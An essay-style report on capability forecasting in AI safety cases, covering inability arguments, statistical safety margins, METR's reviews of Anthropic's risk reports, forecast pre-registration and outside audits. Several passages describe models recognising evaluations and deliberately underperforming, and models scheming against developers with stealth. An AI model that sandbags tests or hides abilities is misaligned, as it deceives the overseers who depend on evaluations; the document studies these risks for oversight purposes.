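A developer making an inability argument has to judge that its tests drew out the model's full ability. The 100 failures in the invented example don't prove inability, because a model that succeeds on 0.3% of attempts has a 74% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. A customer who made 1,000 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testers can narrow this gap by paying for more attempts. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that cheaper tests risk underestimating what models can do, and said readers should always interpret a cyber result in light of the test's computing budget (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)).

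More attempts don't help if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August argument, saying that its models may recognise evaluations more often, and may have stronger covert abilities, than it believes.

The developer also has to judge whether test scores predict what the model can do in use. The copied network may be easier or harder to break into than a real one, and a real attacker would add skills of their own. Some tests are too easy to show the limit of a model's ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability without writing harder tasks. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this view partly on the trend in earlier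 models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

Outside testers can therefore come to rely on the developer's judgement too. METR (2026) had access to the next version, Mythos 5.1, for ten working days, but worked mainly from background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If Anthropic's staff had failed to draw out the model's full ability on those benchmarks, METR might not have caught the mistake with its own small set of tests.

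A third judgement concerns which abilities a given harm requires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines an argument that a model can't cause harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers, if it lacks stealth and an awareness of its own situation. But nobody had shown that every route to harm requires both abilities. A model without stealth might still do damage if nobody was monitoring it. The full version of the safety case, written for a company called RobotCorp, closed this gap by considering each route separately and adding safeguards.

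Finally, the developer has to forecast that the system's ability will stay below the threshold until the next test. Sometimes the forecast covers models that don't exist yet. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in its first trial risk report that its low estimate of the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. The August 2026 report lists a sudden change in ability with scale as another limitation. Developers' record can inform this judgement better than any other in an inability argument, because this judgement is the most like the forecasts they have made before matches and releases.

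### Turning past errors into a safety margin

In another invented example, a developer has set a danger threshold of 70% on a hacking test and forecasts that its next model will score 60%. Whether ten points is a safe margin depends on how wrong its forecasts usually are. The errors in its five previous forecasts of this kind, measured as the actual score minus the forecast, were −7, −1, 0, +1 and +7 points.

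The average error is zero. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation: add up the squared distances from the average (100), divide by one less than the number of forecasts (4) and take the square root. This gives 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, then

chance of crossing = P(Z > (threshold − forecast − average error)/spread),

where Z is a number drawn from the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Here (70 − 60 − 0)/5 = 2, and Z is greater than 2 only 2.3% of the time. The table shows what happens if the developer's record is worse.

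| Average past error | Spread of past errors | Chance that the next model crosses the threshold | Margin needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 2.3% | 12 points |
| 0 | 10 points | 15.9% | 23 points |
| +5 (models score higher than forecast) | 5 points | 15.9% | 17 points |
| +5 | 10 points | 30.9% | 28 points |

Doubling the spread makes a crossing seven times as likely, and so does a steady underestimate of five points. A developer that notices the underestimate can add five points to its forecasts. It would then see that the next model will probably score around 65%, much closer to the threshold than it had thought, though the correction would not make the model any safer. The developer can't correct for the spread in the same way, because it doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be too low.

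Even 2.3% is too low, because five past errors are too few to measure the spread accurately. The standard correction replaces the bell curve with the wider t-distribution and adds some uncertainty about the average, which raises the chance of crossing to 7.1%. Neither curve accounts for an ability that appears suddenly after a long run of small errors.

Published errors for language models suggest that some real spreads are much wider than 5 points. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests of forecasts for larger models, the median error was 21 points for ordinary scaling laws and 4.3 points for the new method. If such errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the spreads are about 31 and 6.4 points. The chance of crossing a ten-point margin would then be about 37% with the ordinary laws and 6% with the new method. The 37% is not typical, because these tests deliberately included cases that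 are hard for ordinary scaling laws. But developers also find dangerous abilities hard to forecast, often for the same reason: small models score close to zero.

### Why guessing too low is the dangerous error

Developers do little harm by underrating their program before a match. DeepMind gave AlphaGo even odds against Lee Sedol, which only made its victory more impressive. In an inability argument, however, a low forecast is the developer's reason for leaving out safeguards. A developer that underestimates its model's ability therefore overestimates its safety, and people will use the model without protections it needs. If the developer overestimates the model's ability instead, it loses some time and money.

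Ordinary accuracy scores don't capture this difference. Squared error, for example, penalizes a forecast ten points too low as much as one ten points too high. A safety decision should weigh the two errors by their consequences. Suppose applying safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit, and lacking them when they are needed causes a loss of 100. If the chance of crossing the threshold is p, releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 100p, so the safeguards are worth applying whenever p is above 1%. The developer in the example expects the model to score well below the threshold, but by this rule it should still apply them, because the chance of crossing is 2.3% even in the best case.

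Companies also get less help noticing underestimates than overestimates. Customers complain when a product is worse than its maker promised, and journalists write about missed dates, but few people object when a model exceeds expectations. Several underestimates, including the one about OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad model, became public only because a developer chose to mention them.

A developer gains from a high estimate of its system's ability when it is looking for customers or investors, but from a low estimate when it is arguing that the system needs no further safeguards. Musk's optimism about Grok 5 is therefore no reason to expect xAI to overestimate its systems' abilities in its safety cases.

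### How far to rely on developers

Developers' forecasts deserve consideration because developers can test models that outsiders have never seen and know what data and training went into them. Some of their recorded forecasts have been very accurate, such as Marin's forecast of the loss of its largest Delphi run. Outsiders without this access are not a safe substitute. Superforecasters badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, and a similar panel could make a worse mistake in an inability argument than the developer would.

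A developer loses time and money if it concludes that its model is dangerous, and it decides which forecasts and results to publish, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Developers have also erred in both directions, which makes their forecasts hard to correct. If they always guessed ten points too low, a regulator could add ten points. But the Deep Blue team greatly overestimated its machine, while OpenAI's staff seem to have underestimated their Olympiad model.

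These points suggest dividing the work. Developers are the best source of measurements, provided that somebody checks them, but they are a poor choice to decide how much error to allow for in their own forecasts. An outsider who doesn't know how to build a model can do that with a complete list of past forecasts and results.

One could object that predictions about matches are irrelevant to safety cases. Chess and Go programs have one well-defined skill, and their developers wanted to show as much of it as possible. A language model has many skills, and a company testing it for dangerous ones has less reason to want a high score. The people and methods also differ, so the number of matches DeepMind or OpenAI predicted correctly can't show how reliable a forecast about biological weapons is.

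Teams preparing programs such as AlphaGo and Libratus for matches against people had to make an inference that safety cases also require. They could measure a program's strength in one setting and had to predict it in another. Games between programs exaggerated AlphaGo's strength against people and probably understated Libratus's. A developer that tests a model on a copy of a computer network to predict what it could do on real ones could likewise overestimate or underestimate its abilities.

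The match teams also had advantages that safety testers lack, including exact rules, an undisputed result within days and a strong incentive to bring out the system's full ability. Forecasts made without those advantages are unlikely to be generally more accurate. Safety forecasts may be easier in one respect, since a developer often has to predict only a small step from a model it has just tested, whereas AlphaGo improved greatly between its matches against Fan Hui and Lee. The match record is a reason to want a wide margin, but developers can't use it to decide how many points wide the margin should be. For that, they need a record of forecast errors on the tests they use for dangerous abilities.

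### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments. In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' wishes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect it if the risk were higher.

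METR's agreement therefore depends largely on what the models can't do. That reason will weaken as the models improve, even if nothing else changes, and METR estimated two weeks later that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If Anthropic can't detect a higher risk, it may also not notice when its models gain the abilities its argument assumes they lack.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion in response to Anthropic's comments. The published review is quite critical, which suggests that Anthropic did not use its veto to protect its reputation. But under such terms, readers can't know whether a harsher review exists. METR expected different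 terms for later work, and in November it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material.

In earlier reviews, METR also found Anthropic's conclusions more convincing than the arguments for them. In March 2026 it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). It agreed partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model posed very little risk by automating research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any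 important field.

Anthropic could not have used that later evidence when it decided to release the model. Its conclusion seems to have been correct, but a company can reach a correct conclusion with a weak argument. Weeks without an incident are also limited evidence of safety. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a major incident in that time, there would still be a 95% chance of seeing none.

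### Recording forecasts and their errors

Developers could build a better record by pre-registering forecasts with an outside body, as scientists do with experiments. Before a training run, the developer would state which tests it will use, how many attempts and how much computing power the model will get, and how the outside body should judge the forecast. It would also give a range of scores, such as a median with 5th and 95th percentiles. The body could then check whether, across many forecasts, about 90% of results fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

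The developer could keep the forecast secret until the result is known, publishing only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. But a company could publish ten hashes and later release only the three forecasts that make it look good. To prevent this, the outside body would need to hold all ten documents and report on every one, including forecasts for runs that the company abandoned.

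After each result, the body would publish the error. Outsiders could then calculate the average and spread of the errors and see how large a margin the developer needs. A list of errors would help rival developers much less than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, particularly if the body published the differences between forecasts and scores without the scores.

A developer would gain little from vague forecasts under this system. It could avoid being wrong by giving a very wide range for every test, but a wide range implies a substantial chance of crossing the threshold, so the developer would have to apply safeguards sooner. Deliberately high forecasts would have the same effect.

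Building a useful record would take time, though, because errors on the same model tend to go together. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1. If it had forecast all of them, and the errors on any two benchmarks had a correlation of r = 0.3, the average error would be about as informative as the average of

212/(1 + 211 × 0.3) = 3.3

independent errors. Adding more benchmarks would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/0.3. Only forecasts for more models would, and a company releases just a few major models a year. Pooling the records of several developers would be faster, provided that they forecast in similar ways.

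Pre-registration also works only for claims that a test can settle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should spend less effort checking safety cases and more producing and publishing concrete evidence, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the investigators. Cotra works for METR, which carries out such investigations, but her point about precision is hard to dispute. A developer can register a forecast of a model's score on a hacking test, but it would struggle to register a forecast that the model won't work against its developers, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

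Until developers have good records, the simplest remedy is a wider margin. In the invented example, a developer with the worst record in the table would need a margin of 28 points, so it would apply safeguards to any model it expected to score above 42%. Those safeguards would often be unnecessary, and their cost gives companies a reason to resist wide margins. Margins also require a test with room above the threshold. If models already solve nearly every task, as they do on some of Anthropic's clearest tests of research ability, a large increase in ability can raise the score only slightly.

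### What outside audits can add

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). An auditor could start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding.

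Two people in the auditing business have criticised the accord for leaving auditors unregulated. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careful auditors could lose business to careless ones. Both critics work for firms that would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the problem they describe is real, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. METR avoids part of this problem by working for Anthropic without pay, though it still depends on the company for access. METR wrote the first draft of its summary on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

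Auditors are used to checking whether records are complete, so they could confirm that a developer registered its forecasts before the results, left none out and calculated its margin correctly. An ordinary audit firm would find it much harder to judge whether staff had drawn out a model's full ability, because that takes researchers who can run the model themselves, with enough time and computing power to try methods that the developer did not.

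Illinois has gone further than the White House by making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary promise, but developers can release new models more often than once a year. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about five months in 2026. At that pace, auditors would often check a forecast only after the company had replaced the model. That would be too late to prevent an unsafe release, but they could still add the error to the developer's record before it forecast its next model's performance.
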